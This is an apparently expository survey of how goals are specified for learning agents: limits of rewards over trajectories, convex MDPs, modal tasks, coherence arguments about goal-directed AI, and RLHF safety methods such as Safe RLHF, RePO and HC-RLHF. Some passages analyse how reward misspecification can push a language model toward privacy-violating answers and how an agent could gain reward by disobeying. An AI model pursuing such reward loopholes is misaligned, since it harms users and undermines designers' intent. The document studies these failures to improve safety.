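Suppose a designer ranks a quick delivery by a robot above a slow one, and a slow one above none. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. The robot can either make a slow delivery for certain or try a gate that is open half the time. If the gate is open, the delivery is quick, and if it is shut, there is no delivery. Trying the gate has an expected utility of 5 under both sets of utilities. The slow delivery has a utility of 9 under the first set and 1 under the second, so the first set favors the slow delivery and the second favors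 trying the gate.

A ranking does settle some choices between gambles. If one option has at least as high a chance of a quick delivery as another, and at least as high a chance of any delivery, it is at least as good under every utility that fits the ranking. The ranking doesn't settle the choice here, because the gate has the better chance of a quick delivery and the slow route has the better chance of any delivery.

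*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that preferences over all lotteries over possible trajectories determine the return up to a positive multiplier and an added constant, neither of which affects any choice. A complete ranking of trajectories, even one that also ranks parts of trajectories, can determine much less. In some environments, the ranking stays the same under any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero, such as changing 10, 9 and 0 to 10, 1 and 0. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives similar examples, in which two reward functions produce the same preferences between short stretches of behaviour but different best actions.

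Longer trajectories can reveal more. Skalse and Abate's theorem on affine transformations implies that if a designer wants to maximise the average return, a complete ranking of all sequences of states and actions would identify the return up to a multiplier and a constant, at the usual discount factors. But a cautious designer who wants to maximise the average square root of the return ranks every trajectory in the same order, so the ranking can't show which of the two attitudes the designer has.

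### Goals about the mix of runs

Even a utility for every trajectory can't express some goals. Suppose a building has two identical corridors, A and B, and the manager wants the robot to use each on half of its runs so that the floors wear evenly. Let u(A) and u(B) be the scores for a run through each corridor. If the robot uses A with probability p, its expected score is

p · u(A) + (1 − p) · u(B)

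An even split maximises this only if the two scores are equal, in which case every other value of p does equally well. Memory within a run doesn't help, because the scores can already depend on everything that happens in the run.

The manager could treat the robot's whole working life as one trajectory and score it by how evenly it used the corridors. The robot might then alternate between them. That would satisfy a manager who wants the floors to wear evenly, but not one who wants to stop thieves from predicting the robot's route.

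Fairness between groups raises the same problem. Suppose a lender's program decides on one applicant per run and should approve the same share of applicants from two groups. The policies of approving everyone and approving no one both achieve this, but approving only one group doesn't. Tossing a coin to choose between approving everyone and approving no one gives each applicant a 50 per cent chance of approval, and so does tossing a coin to choose between approving only the first group and approving only the second. The two coin tosses produce the same probability distribution over runs, so they must have the same expected score. Therefore, no score can rank both of the equal policies above both of the unequal ones.

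A preference over lotteries can express these goals, but only by violating the independence axiom. Under that axiom, an even mixture of two equally good options can't be better than either.

### Convex MDPs

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies a broad class of such goals. In a convex MDP, the agent looks for a policy whose occupancy measure d minimises a convex function f(d). The occupancy measure gives the share of (discounted) time the agent spends on each action in each state. A function is convex if its value at the midpoint of any two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Maximising an ordinary reward is the special case in which f is linear.

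For example, to make an agent imitate an expert, f can be the squared distance between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's. To make it explore widely, f can be the sum of d·log d over all states and actions, which is lowest when the agent spreads its time as evenly as possible. The lender could use the squared difference between the two approval rates. Limits on average cost also fit this framework.

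Zahavy and colleagues show that for some convex goals, no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the goal. Every fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but a goal such as wide exploration sometimes has none.

Their solution is to let the reward change during learning. In the corridor example, let x be the share of runs through corridor A, and let f(x) = (x − ½)². At every point, a convex curve is as high as the highest of its tangent lines, so

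f(x) = max over λ of [λx − f*(λ)]

Here λ is the slope of a tangent line, and the Fenchel conjugate f*(λ) sets the line's height. For any fixed λ, minimising λx is an ordinary learning problem with a reward of −λ for using corridor A. The robot always uses B if λ is positive and always uses A if λ is negative. At the bottom of the bowl the tangent is flat, so λ is 0 and all policies earn the same reward.

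This turns the problem into a game in which the policy player picks a policy to minimize λx − f*(λ) and the cost player picks λ to maximize it. A simple rule for the cost player is to set λ to the slope of f at x̄, the average share of A over all the policies so far. Here that slope is 2(x̄ − ½).

Suppose the robot always uses A in the first round. Then x̄ is 1 and λ is 1, so using A now earns −1 and the robot switches to B. After two rounds x̄ is ½ and λ is 0, so both corridors earn the same reward. If the robot breaks ties in favour of A, x̄ rises to ⅔ after the third round, λ becomes ⅓, and the robot goes back to B. After 101 rounds, the average share of A is 51/101, or 50.5 per cent.

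The average policy approaches the best one as long as neither player does much worse over time than the best fixed choice in hindsight. With standard learning algorithms, the error after K rounds is at most proportional to 1/√K. The latest policy may be poor, as with a changing multiplier on a cost budget, so the robot can instead pick one of its past policies at random at the start of each run.

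An ordinary reward-maximising learner can solve these problems, and in that sense the paper's title is true. But the rewards come from a rule that depends on what the agent did in earlier rounds, and f defines the goal, so the method makes the goal learnable without finding a reward that expresses it.

### One run or many

A convex MDP scores a policy on its average behavior over many runs, which can hide what happens in each one. Suppose we want a robot to explore two rooms. One policy picks a room by coin toss and stays there for the whole run. Another spends half of every run in each room. On average, both spend half their time in each room, so f gives them the same score, even though the first explores only one room per run.

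Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish between applying the function to the average occupancy and averaging the function's value over single runs. The second is an expected utility over trajectories. An ordinary reward can express it if the state is the whole history and the reward at the end is the score. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so three rooms and 12 steps give 531,441 sequences of rooms. But if the score depends only on how often the agent visited each room, a running tally of visits can replace the full history, and only 91 final tallies are possible.

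Mutti and colleagues tested both kinds of goal in very small environments. In an exploration task, the best policy for a single run used the history of visited states to cover the states evenly every time, while the best policy for the average over many runs chose actions at random and sometimes covered the states unevenly. The results were similar when the agent had to match an expert that spent a third of its time in one state and two thirds in another.

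They also prove that the loss from optimising the wrong version shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n when the designer judges the agent on n runs together, so it can be large when n is 1. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the two versions can also differ when runs never end. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) looks for good single-run policies by planning while the agent acts.

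According to Mutti and colleagues, the average version can express more rankings of policies, while the single-run version is better at ranking trajectories. A manager who wants a thousand robots to wear floors evenly needs the average version, but a rescue team that sends one robot into a building once needs the single-run version.

### What the agent could have done

The instruction "You should always be able to return to the start" requires that a robot be able to go back, whether or not it ever does. Skalse and Abate call instructions like this modal tasks, after the philosophers' term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

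Suppose a robot enters a courtyard and stays there. In one building the door locks behind it, and in another the door stays open. The trajectory is the same in both buildings, but the robot has broken the instruction only in the first. A utility over trajectories has to give both runs the same value, however much of the past it takes into account.

To express such tasks, Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as a function R◇(s, a, τ) of the state s, the action a and the transition function τ, which gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For example, a modal reward could give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the robot can't get back to the start.

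They prove that for any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way as the modal reward. The designer can put the known τ into the formula, which leaves a function of s and a. But no single ordinary reward does this in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous". This second half of the theorem follows directly from their definition, because they call a modal reward vacuous when such an ordinary reward exists.

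The courtyard example shows that some modal rewards aren't vacuous. If the courtyard has a parcel to collect, the designer wants the robot to go in when the door stays open and keep out when it locks. Under an ordinary reward, "go in and stay" has the same return in both buildings, and so does "stay in the hall". The reward must therefore rank the two policies the same way in both buildings.

With a map, a computer can list every state from which the start is reachable by searching backwards from the start. But the agent often has no map, and the list becomes wrong when somebody changes a lock. The designer could also add "the door locks" to the state so that an ordinary reward can depend on it, but this works only for obstacles the designer anticipates. Linear temporal logic has the same limitation as ordinary rewards because its formulas describe only what happens along a run. Computation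 tree logic also covers the other ways a run could continue, so it can express many modal statements.

Skalse and Abate argue that modal tasks could make agents more robust. An agent trained in a simulator might learn to avoid unsafe states by a narrow margin, which is dangerous if the simulator underestimates the risks. Telling it to avoid any state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves more room for error.

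They also connect modal tasks to research on side effects, which aims to stop agents from causing damage that the designer forgot to mention. One approach is to penalise an agent for losing options. Suppose a robot can move between ten rooms, one of which contains a vase that is either intact or broken. There are 20 possible states, and breaking the vase puts ten of them permanently out of reach. With a penalty of 0.1 per lost state, the robot receives a total penalty of 1 for breaking the vase, even if the designer never thought about vases. However, if the robot's task is to deliver a parcel, handing it over may be just as irreversible, so the same penalty can discourage the delivery.

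### Harm outside the record

A trajectory contains only what the designer's model records, which in Skalse and Abate's definition means states and actions. If a hospital robot's states don't include whether the patients are asleep, a run that wakes a patient and one that doesn't can be the same trajectory, so the designer can't rank one above the other. A broken vase that a customer reports is an easier case, because the designer observes it and can base a reward on it.

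Sometimes the designer can use a recorded event as a stand-in for an unrecorded one. If one in five fast trips at night wakes a patient, penalizing every such trip by one fifth of the harm of waking a patient gives the right penalty on average. But if the hospital moves the ward next to the robot's route and the rate rises to one in two, the penalty becomes too small, and the designer can't tell this from the robot's records.

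A better solution is to record more, for example with a noise sensor in the ward, though somebody first has to realise that noise matters. In principle, the designer could define a trajectory as the complete history of the world, which omits nothing, but a definition that broad has the opposite problem.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Coherence arguments try to show that an agent should maximise expected utility because otherwise it will follow a plan that is worse, by its own standards, than some other plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used them to argue that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. If that is right, it seems natural to model a very capable AI system as an expected utility maximiser, a kind of agent that many people consider dangerous.

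Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), replies that we can infer nothing from this about how such a system will act. For any deterministic policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum. A robot that constantly twitches therefore maximises expected utility for some utility function, as does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

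This resembles the obedience reward for the delivery robot, but it depends on the whole history instead of the current state, so it also covers policies with memory. It needs a small change if the agent can affect how long a run lasts. A robot whose policy leads it to shut down after three steps would get 3 in total, but could get more by disobeying once and then collecting 1 per step for much longer. Giving 0 for obedience and −1 for disobedience, as the obedience reward does, removes this incentive to disobey.

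The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't rule out such utilities. In a world without chance, the axioms require little more than transitive preferences over outcomes. If an outcome is a complete history, an observer can always suppose that the agent preferred the history it chose to all the others. The axioms are more restrictive if outcomes are snapshots of the world, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility must be about snapshots. Snapshots also leave out things that people care about.

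Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the difference with a traveller who pays to get to Paris and then pays to get home. The money was wasted if we judge only by where the traveller ends up, but the traveller may have wanted this history, with a few days in Paris in the middle.

### Replies to Shah

Few of the replies dispute the construction itself. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo concludes that Shah is broadly right but that the issue is more complicated. In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

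Grace objects that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible, and that an agent's behaviour can look coherent to an observer and still conflict with the preferences that produce it. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for 7 dollars, and then saves a dollar by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars for less than the original membership offered. Some utility function over histories fits these choices perfectly. But if the program wants good memberships and low costs, and weighs them inconsistently, then the program, its makers and its users have a reason to change how it behaves.

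Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, because inconsistent agents waste effort working against themselves. For example, an agent that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades. She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, since nobody knows how strong these pressures are, and humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years.

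Shah and Grace can both be right. Shah's argument is about what follows from coherence alone. He agrees that nobody would build an intelligent agent that only twitches, but that is a fact about people rather than a consequence of the axioms. Training also rules out behaviour that the axioms allow. If engineers reward a robot for delivering parcels, training will eliminate most policies that ignore parcels, even though each of those policies maximises some utility function.

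Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), disputes an earlier step in the original argument. He says that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent that fails to maximise expected utility risks following a plan that is worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, establishes which preferences a utility function can represent, but not what happens to an agent with other preferences.

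### Too narrow and too broad

Utilities over trajectories can fit any behaviour, but they can't express an even split between two corridors. These claims are compatible because they use different tests. Shah's construction makes a given deterministic policy optimal, which is the weakest test of whether a utility expresses a goal, but it doesn't rank the remaining policies as the designer would. A utility over trajectories can at most make a policy that tosses a coin tie with the policies it mixes. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use the stricter test of policy orderings to compare ways of stating objectives.

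The complaints also conflict, because adding detail to trajectories lets them express more goals but makes the axioms easier to satisfy. The Allais paradox is an example, and Grace notes that people stubbornly remain incoherent on it. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. No utility function that depends only on the money fits both choices, because together they violate independence.

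Suppose the record also includes what the person turned down. Let the utilities be 10 for one million, 12 for five million, −20 for nothing after refusing a sure million, and 0 for nothing otherwise. The sure million then has a utility of 10, and the first gamble has an expected utility of 9.9. In the second choice, the chance of five million has an expected utility of 1.2, and the chance of one million 1.1. Both preferences now maximise expected utility. The added detail is a modal fact, about what the person could have had. It may describe a real regret, but if an observer can freely add such details, no pattern of choices can violate expected utility theory.

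A useful definition of a goal therefore has to limit which details can affect the utility. Temporal γ-indifference does this by tying the value of a run to the values of its parts. A definition could also require the same utility to apply in many environments. "One point for each parcel delivered" meets this requirement because it gives a robot a goal even in an unmapped building. By contrast, Shah's utility for the twitching robot only restates the robot's policy.

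## Rewards learned from human comparisons

Few people could write a formula for a goal such as helpfulness in a language model's answers, but most can say which of two answers is more helpful. Engineers therefore often learn the reward from such comparisons, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, or two clips of a robot, and pick the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to give each answer a numerical score that fits these choices. A learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

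The usual link between choices and numbers is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers A to B to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The model sets the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another as the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1.1 gives 75 per cent, 2.2 gives 90 per cent and 4.6 gives 99 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that the model assumes each answer has a latent "quality". Only differences in reward affect the fit, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the fit unchanged.

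### The hidden scale

Without the logistic curve, the comparisons would give only a ranking, which is not enough to decide many choices between gambles. The curve turns the ranking into a scale by assuming that people disagree more when two answers are closer in quality. The sizes of the differences in reward come from this assumption about noise, because nobody asked the annotators to compare gambles.

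Suppose 99 per cent of annotators prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, but only 75 per cent prefer an answer with the right drug dose to one with the wrong dose, because many can't tell which dose is right. The differences in reward are 4.6 and 1.1, so the spelling mistake lowers the reward about four times as much as the wrong dose does.

The ratio depends on the assumed shape of the noise curve. If the noise follows a bell curve instead, the same percentages make the penalty for the spelling mistake 3.4 times that for the other error, rather than 4.2 times. Both curves fit the two percentages exactly, so these choices can't be used to tell which ratio is right. A language model choosing between a small chance of one error and a larger chance of the other will still act on whichever ratio follows from the engineers' assumption.

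### How a prohibition gets lost

Suppose a reward model adds a score for helpfulness to a penalty for breaking a rule. A user asks for a stranger's home address. An answer that gives the address gets +3 for helpfulness and −2 for violating privacy, a total of +1. A refusal gets 0, so it scores lower than the answer that violates privacy.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of 1 in favour of the violating answer means that about 73 per cent of annotators would choose it. Training for the highest reward pushes the language model towards giving that answer every time, so the 27 per cent who would choose the other answer have almost no influence on the result.

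If the annotators always reject violations, no finite difference in reward fits their choices perfectly, because the predicted probability of rejection approaches 1 without reaching it. Training therefore keeps widening the difference, but more and more slowly, and ends while it is still finite. At a difference of 10, one more comparison pushes the two rewards apart about 11,000 times more weakly than at a difference of 0.

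Labelling mistakes also keep the gap finite. If annotators pick the violating answer once in 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is 4.6, and at once in 1,000 it is 6.9. The size of the gap then depends much more on how carefully people label answers than on how bad a violation is. With a gap of 6.9, the language model would still earn more reward on average by taking a 1 per cent chance of a violation for any gain in helpfulness above 0.07.

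An additive reward model can also fail on answers unlike those the annotators saw. If the violating answers in the data had a helpfulness of 3, a gap of 6.9 implies a violation score of −9.9. An answer with a helpfulness of 10 would then again score higher than a refusal.

The addition causes part of this problem. A single reward could instead give 3 to a helpful answer that breaks no rule, 0 to a refusal and −2 to any violation, however helpful. This ranks answers correctly when their outcomes are certain, and a neural network can learn it if the data include very helpful violations. But the penalty is still finite, so an answer that might break a rule can have a higher expected reward than a refusal.

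### Circular choices

Annotators who are each consistent can still produce cyclic preferences as a group, just as the three criteria did for the robot's routes. For example, two thirds may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A single number for each answer can't reproduce this cycle. The best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair.

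When majority preferences form a cycle and some majorities are larger than others, the fitted rewards can contradict one of them. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer answer A to B, 90 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. The reward model then predicts that 70 per cent prefer A to C, although most people chose C in direct comparisons. A language model trained on these rewards favours A, and one cannot tell from the rewards that the annotators' choices were circular.

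### Comparing decisions instead of rewards

When annotators compare clips of behaviour, engineers usually take r(A) to be the sum of the rewards in clip A. But annotators may also consider the state the agent is in when the clip ends.

Suppose a robot is four steps from a customer and receives a reward of −1 for each step and +10 for a delivery. In one clip it takes three steps towards the customer, and in another it takes three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, though most people would surely prefer the first.

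W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed a different account in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). In their account, people compare regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. In a world without chance, it is

regret = best return from the start − (reward during the clip + best return from its end)

From its starting point, the robot could earn 10 − 4 = 6. After the first clip it can still earn 9, so the clip's regret is 6 − (−3 + 9) = 0. After the second it can earn only 3, so the regret is 6 − (−3 + 3) = 6. Applied to the difference in regret, the logistic function predicts that more than 99 per cent of people prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues tested both accounts in a simple delivery game and found that regret predicted people's choices better.

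If people compare trajectories by regret but an engineer assumes they compare them by summed reward, the fitted reward will measure how good each decision is rather than represent the goal. In the example, it would be 0 for each step towards the customer and −2 for each step away. Like the obedience reward for the robot at the depot, it can produce the right behaviour on the original map but favours the wrong steps once the customer moves.

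The distinction matters less for single answers from a language model. If the whole answer counts as one step, its regret is the best possible reward for that prompt minus the answer's own reward. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the best possible reward is the same for both and cancels, so the two accounts predict the same choices. The distinction could matter again when annotators judge excerpts from a long task.

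### Separate labels for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) replaced the single judgement with separate ones. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked pairs of answers for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, annotators can rank a thorough answer as more helpful than a refusal but less harmless.

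Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher numbers, on the harmlessness rankings. Rankings determine only the differences between costs, so they can't show which costs are acceptable. To set a threshold, Dai and colleagues treated each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is 0. Training then pushes the costs of unsafe answers above 0 and the costs of safe ones below it.

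They wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but reinforcement learning couldn't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. They enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier that changed during training.

Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and from the second round on they also searched for prompts that drew out harmful answers. The share of answers to the test prompts that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. In human evaluations, the final model also gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A 238-point lead corresponds to winning about 80 per cent of comparisons.

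Annotators also agreed with one another more often when they labelled helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.00 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53 per cent of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. After one round of training on the overall preferences, the model became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also reports that separate labels gave better results for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

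Dai and colleagues then combined the same two models by rewarding each answer with its helpfulness minus its cost times a fixed weight. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the changing multiplier.

This doesn't show that every fixed weight must fail. The penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour makes the objective curved, so a fixed weight can pick out a mixture. Take the robot that may drive fast on 30 per cent of its runs, and suppose its earlier policy was to toss a fair coin. If the drift penalty is 0.5 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best probability of driving fast is

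p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − λ)/0.5))

A weight λ of about 1.42 gives exactly 30 per cent. The experiment is better evidence that the right weight is hard to guess, because the weight depends on the prompts, the drift penalty and the arbitrary scales of two fitted models.

### Safe on average, unsafe on some prompts

A limit on average cost lets very harmless answers make up for harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets a limit of 0, although the second answer is unsafe.

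RePO penalises only costs above 0, as a limit on expected excess does. The table compares it with Safe RLHF, which limits average cost to at most 0.

| Starting model and method | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
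| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

With Safe RLHF, Alpaca's average cost was far below the limit, yet more than 9 per cent of its answers were unsafe even by the cost model used in training. The language model GPT-4 judged a different mix of prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable, but RePO did better in both. By the reward model's scores, Alpaca became slightly more helpful with RePO and slightly less helpful with Safe RLHF. RePO's penalty weight can only rise during training, but a cap keeps the penalty finite, and about 4 per cent of Alpaca's answers were still unsafe.

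Another weakness is that the average cost on new prompts may differ from the average in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF, which trains a model under a stricter limit and then tests it on held-out prompts. If a statistical upper bound on the model's average cost exceeds the original limit, the method returns no model.

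In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10 per cent, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5 per cent, so this result only narrowly supports the claim that the rate stays within 10 per cent. In single trials with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

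The guarantee covers only the average cost, so a model whose answers had costs of −10 and 5 would still pass. It also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. HC-RLHF drops the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero point, on the grounds that they artificially inflate the costs of harmful answers. Its cost model learns only from rankings, which would fit equally well if every cost were 5 higher, so a limit of 0 doesn't correspond to any fixed level of what people consider safe.

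Researchers still use average limits. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Safe RLHF objective as the standard one in its language-model experiment. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the changing multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer, without changing the model's weights.

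### Training on the worst answers

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare whole distributions of costs. Their method, RAD, separately sorts the costs of answers from a new model and a reference model, then compares the two lists rank by rank, from lowest to highest. It adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a threshold. Engineers can give more weight to the highest costs, for example with weights based on CVaR, the average of the worst cases.

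They trained a model with three billion parameters in several versions. The cost model judged 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers safe.

| Ranks that count most | Safe answers | Average cost compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The worst answers only (CVaR) | 97% | Higher |
| The worst answers, with exponential weights | 96% | About the same |
| All ranks equally | 92% | About the same |
| Answers near one chosen rank (VaR) | 88% | Higher |

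The CVaR version gave safe answers most often, even though its average cost was higher and a limit on average cost would have counted that against it. It was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, as measured by the reward model. The paper describes its models as consistently safer than the baselines, but the last two versions in the table didn't beat Safe RLHF, and their results varied a lot between training runs.

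A separate language model compared the CVaR version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It rated the CVaR version less harmful on 28.6 per cent of prompts and more harmful on 24.9 per cent, and rated the two equal on the rest. The win rate varied by about 8 percentage points between training runs, so this is weak evidence of an advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

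The equally weighted version counts improvements but ignores deteriorations, which may explain its mixed results. Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 4, while half of the new model's answers have a cost of −30 and half have a cost of 24. The improvement of 30 on half of the ranks contributes 15 to the total, which exceeds the threshold of 10 used in the experiments, even though costs in the worst half have risen by 20. The paper's guarantee holds only if such deteriorations vanish. According to the paper, they typically shrink towards zero in training.

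### Priorities in language models

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) puts safety strictly first. A model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and produces an improved version. The method prefers the more harmless of two answers and uses helpfulness only to break ties. It then trains the model on these pairs with a logistic loss much like the one used to fit the Bradley–Terry model.

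The training gives each pair of answers a weight that depends on the difference between their total scores, which makes the priority on harmlessness less strict. An answer that scores 9 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness should beat one that scores 8 and 3, but both total 11, so the pair gets a weight of zero and training ignores it.

On one set of prompts, SPA raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmlessness score from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness score from 5.23 to 7.14. On another set, WildGuard, SPA scored 8.85 for harmlessness and 6.22 for helpfulness, while ordinary fine-tuning on example answers scored 9.79 and 3.20. A designer who gave harmlessness strict priority would have to choose ordinary fine-tuning on WildGuard. SPA's result there is attractive because it gives up some harmlessness for much more helpfulness, but strict priority is supposed to rule out that trade.

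In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) tested priorities on a larger model, with about 30 billion parameters, that solved mathematics problems. They wanted correct answers first, then good reasoning, then brevity. Training with equal weights on all three shortened the average answer from 16,300 tokens (short pieces of text) to 6,200 and lowered accuracy from 71.1 to 55.9 per cent. With a weight of 25 on correctness, accuracy recovered to 70.0 per cent.

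Their own method uses specialist models as teachers. It checks each answer against the objectives in order of priority, and the specialist for the first objective the answer fails corrects it, so the brevity specialist never corrects a wrong answer. The method also removes any part of a correction that conflicts with a higher-priority specialist. Accuracy rose to 74.5 per cent, and the model kept 46.9 per cent of the brevity specialist's improvement.

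With five objectives, accuracy rose to 74.8 per cent, but two of the lower-priority ones, checking the work and reasoning efficiently, ended slightly lower than they started. Strict priorities can leave later objectives undertrained, because a specialist is used for teaching only when an answer passes all the earlier checks. Jang and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic without a guarantee. The method also benefits from a reliable test of the top priority, since a program can check a mathematical answer more easily than it can check for harm.

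### Asking people about gambles

A designer can test a proposed reward by comparing its rankings of trajectories with a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. When there are no ties, it is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. The pairs can include lotteries over trajectories, so the person can express views about risk.

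In the driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. If the person would rather stay parked, they disagree with the reward on one of the six pairs and agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Lowering the return of a crash to −100 reduces the gamble's expected return to −1 and raises the coefficient to 1. Both rewards would have scored 1 if the person had compared only the three certain outcomes.

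Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between rewards for a small test game. When participants could see the coefficient as well as the reward functions, their success rate at picking rewards that trained good policies rose by 41 per cent. They also reported a lower mental workload, and 82 per cent preferred having the coefficient. The group was small, and the participants chose among existing rewards instead of writing their own.

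The coefficient assumes that the person's preferences aren't circular, and it gives every pair the same weight. A reward that ranks 99 pairs as the person does and one pair the opposite way scores 0.98, even if that one pair involves a fatal crash. A designer who wants to rule out an outcome absolutely would need to inspect the disagreements as well as the score.

### Learning a limit from whole runs

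People can sometimes recognise an unacceptable run without being able to state the rule it broke. For example, it may be acceptable for a car to leave its lane briefly at low speed to avoid a pothole, but not at high speed on a clear road. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) learns such limits from labels that mark a whole run, or the part of it so far, as acceptable or unacceptable.

A neural network assigns each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of these factors is the estimated probability that the run is still acceptable. If three steps have factors of 1, 0.98 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.098, and the third step accounts for most of the drop. The network keeps a summary of earlier steps, so it can score the same action as harmless early in a run and as a violation later. The method assumes that later behaviour can't undo a violation.

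The agent then maximises its ordinary reward while keeping the average estimate above a chosen level, 0.9 in the main experiments. The designer doesn't have to set a cost for each step or decide how much reward would offset a violation. In tests on 12 simulated control tasks, the agents learned to stay within limits they had never been shown. Most of the labels came from a hidden cost function in the simulator, though Low and colleagues also ran a small study with human labels.

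The factors reflect how strongly a step is associated with rejection more than whether it causes rejection. A harmless step that often appears in rejected runs and rarely in accepted ones can therefore get a low factor. Errors also compound over long runs. If each of 1,000 steps has a factor of 0.9999, the estimate for the whole run is only about 0.90. This makes a requirement close to 1 hard to meet, but a requirement of 0.9 may still let the agent behave unacceptably in one run out of ten.

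## How other ways of stating objectives compare, and whether the limits matter

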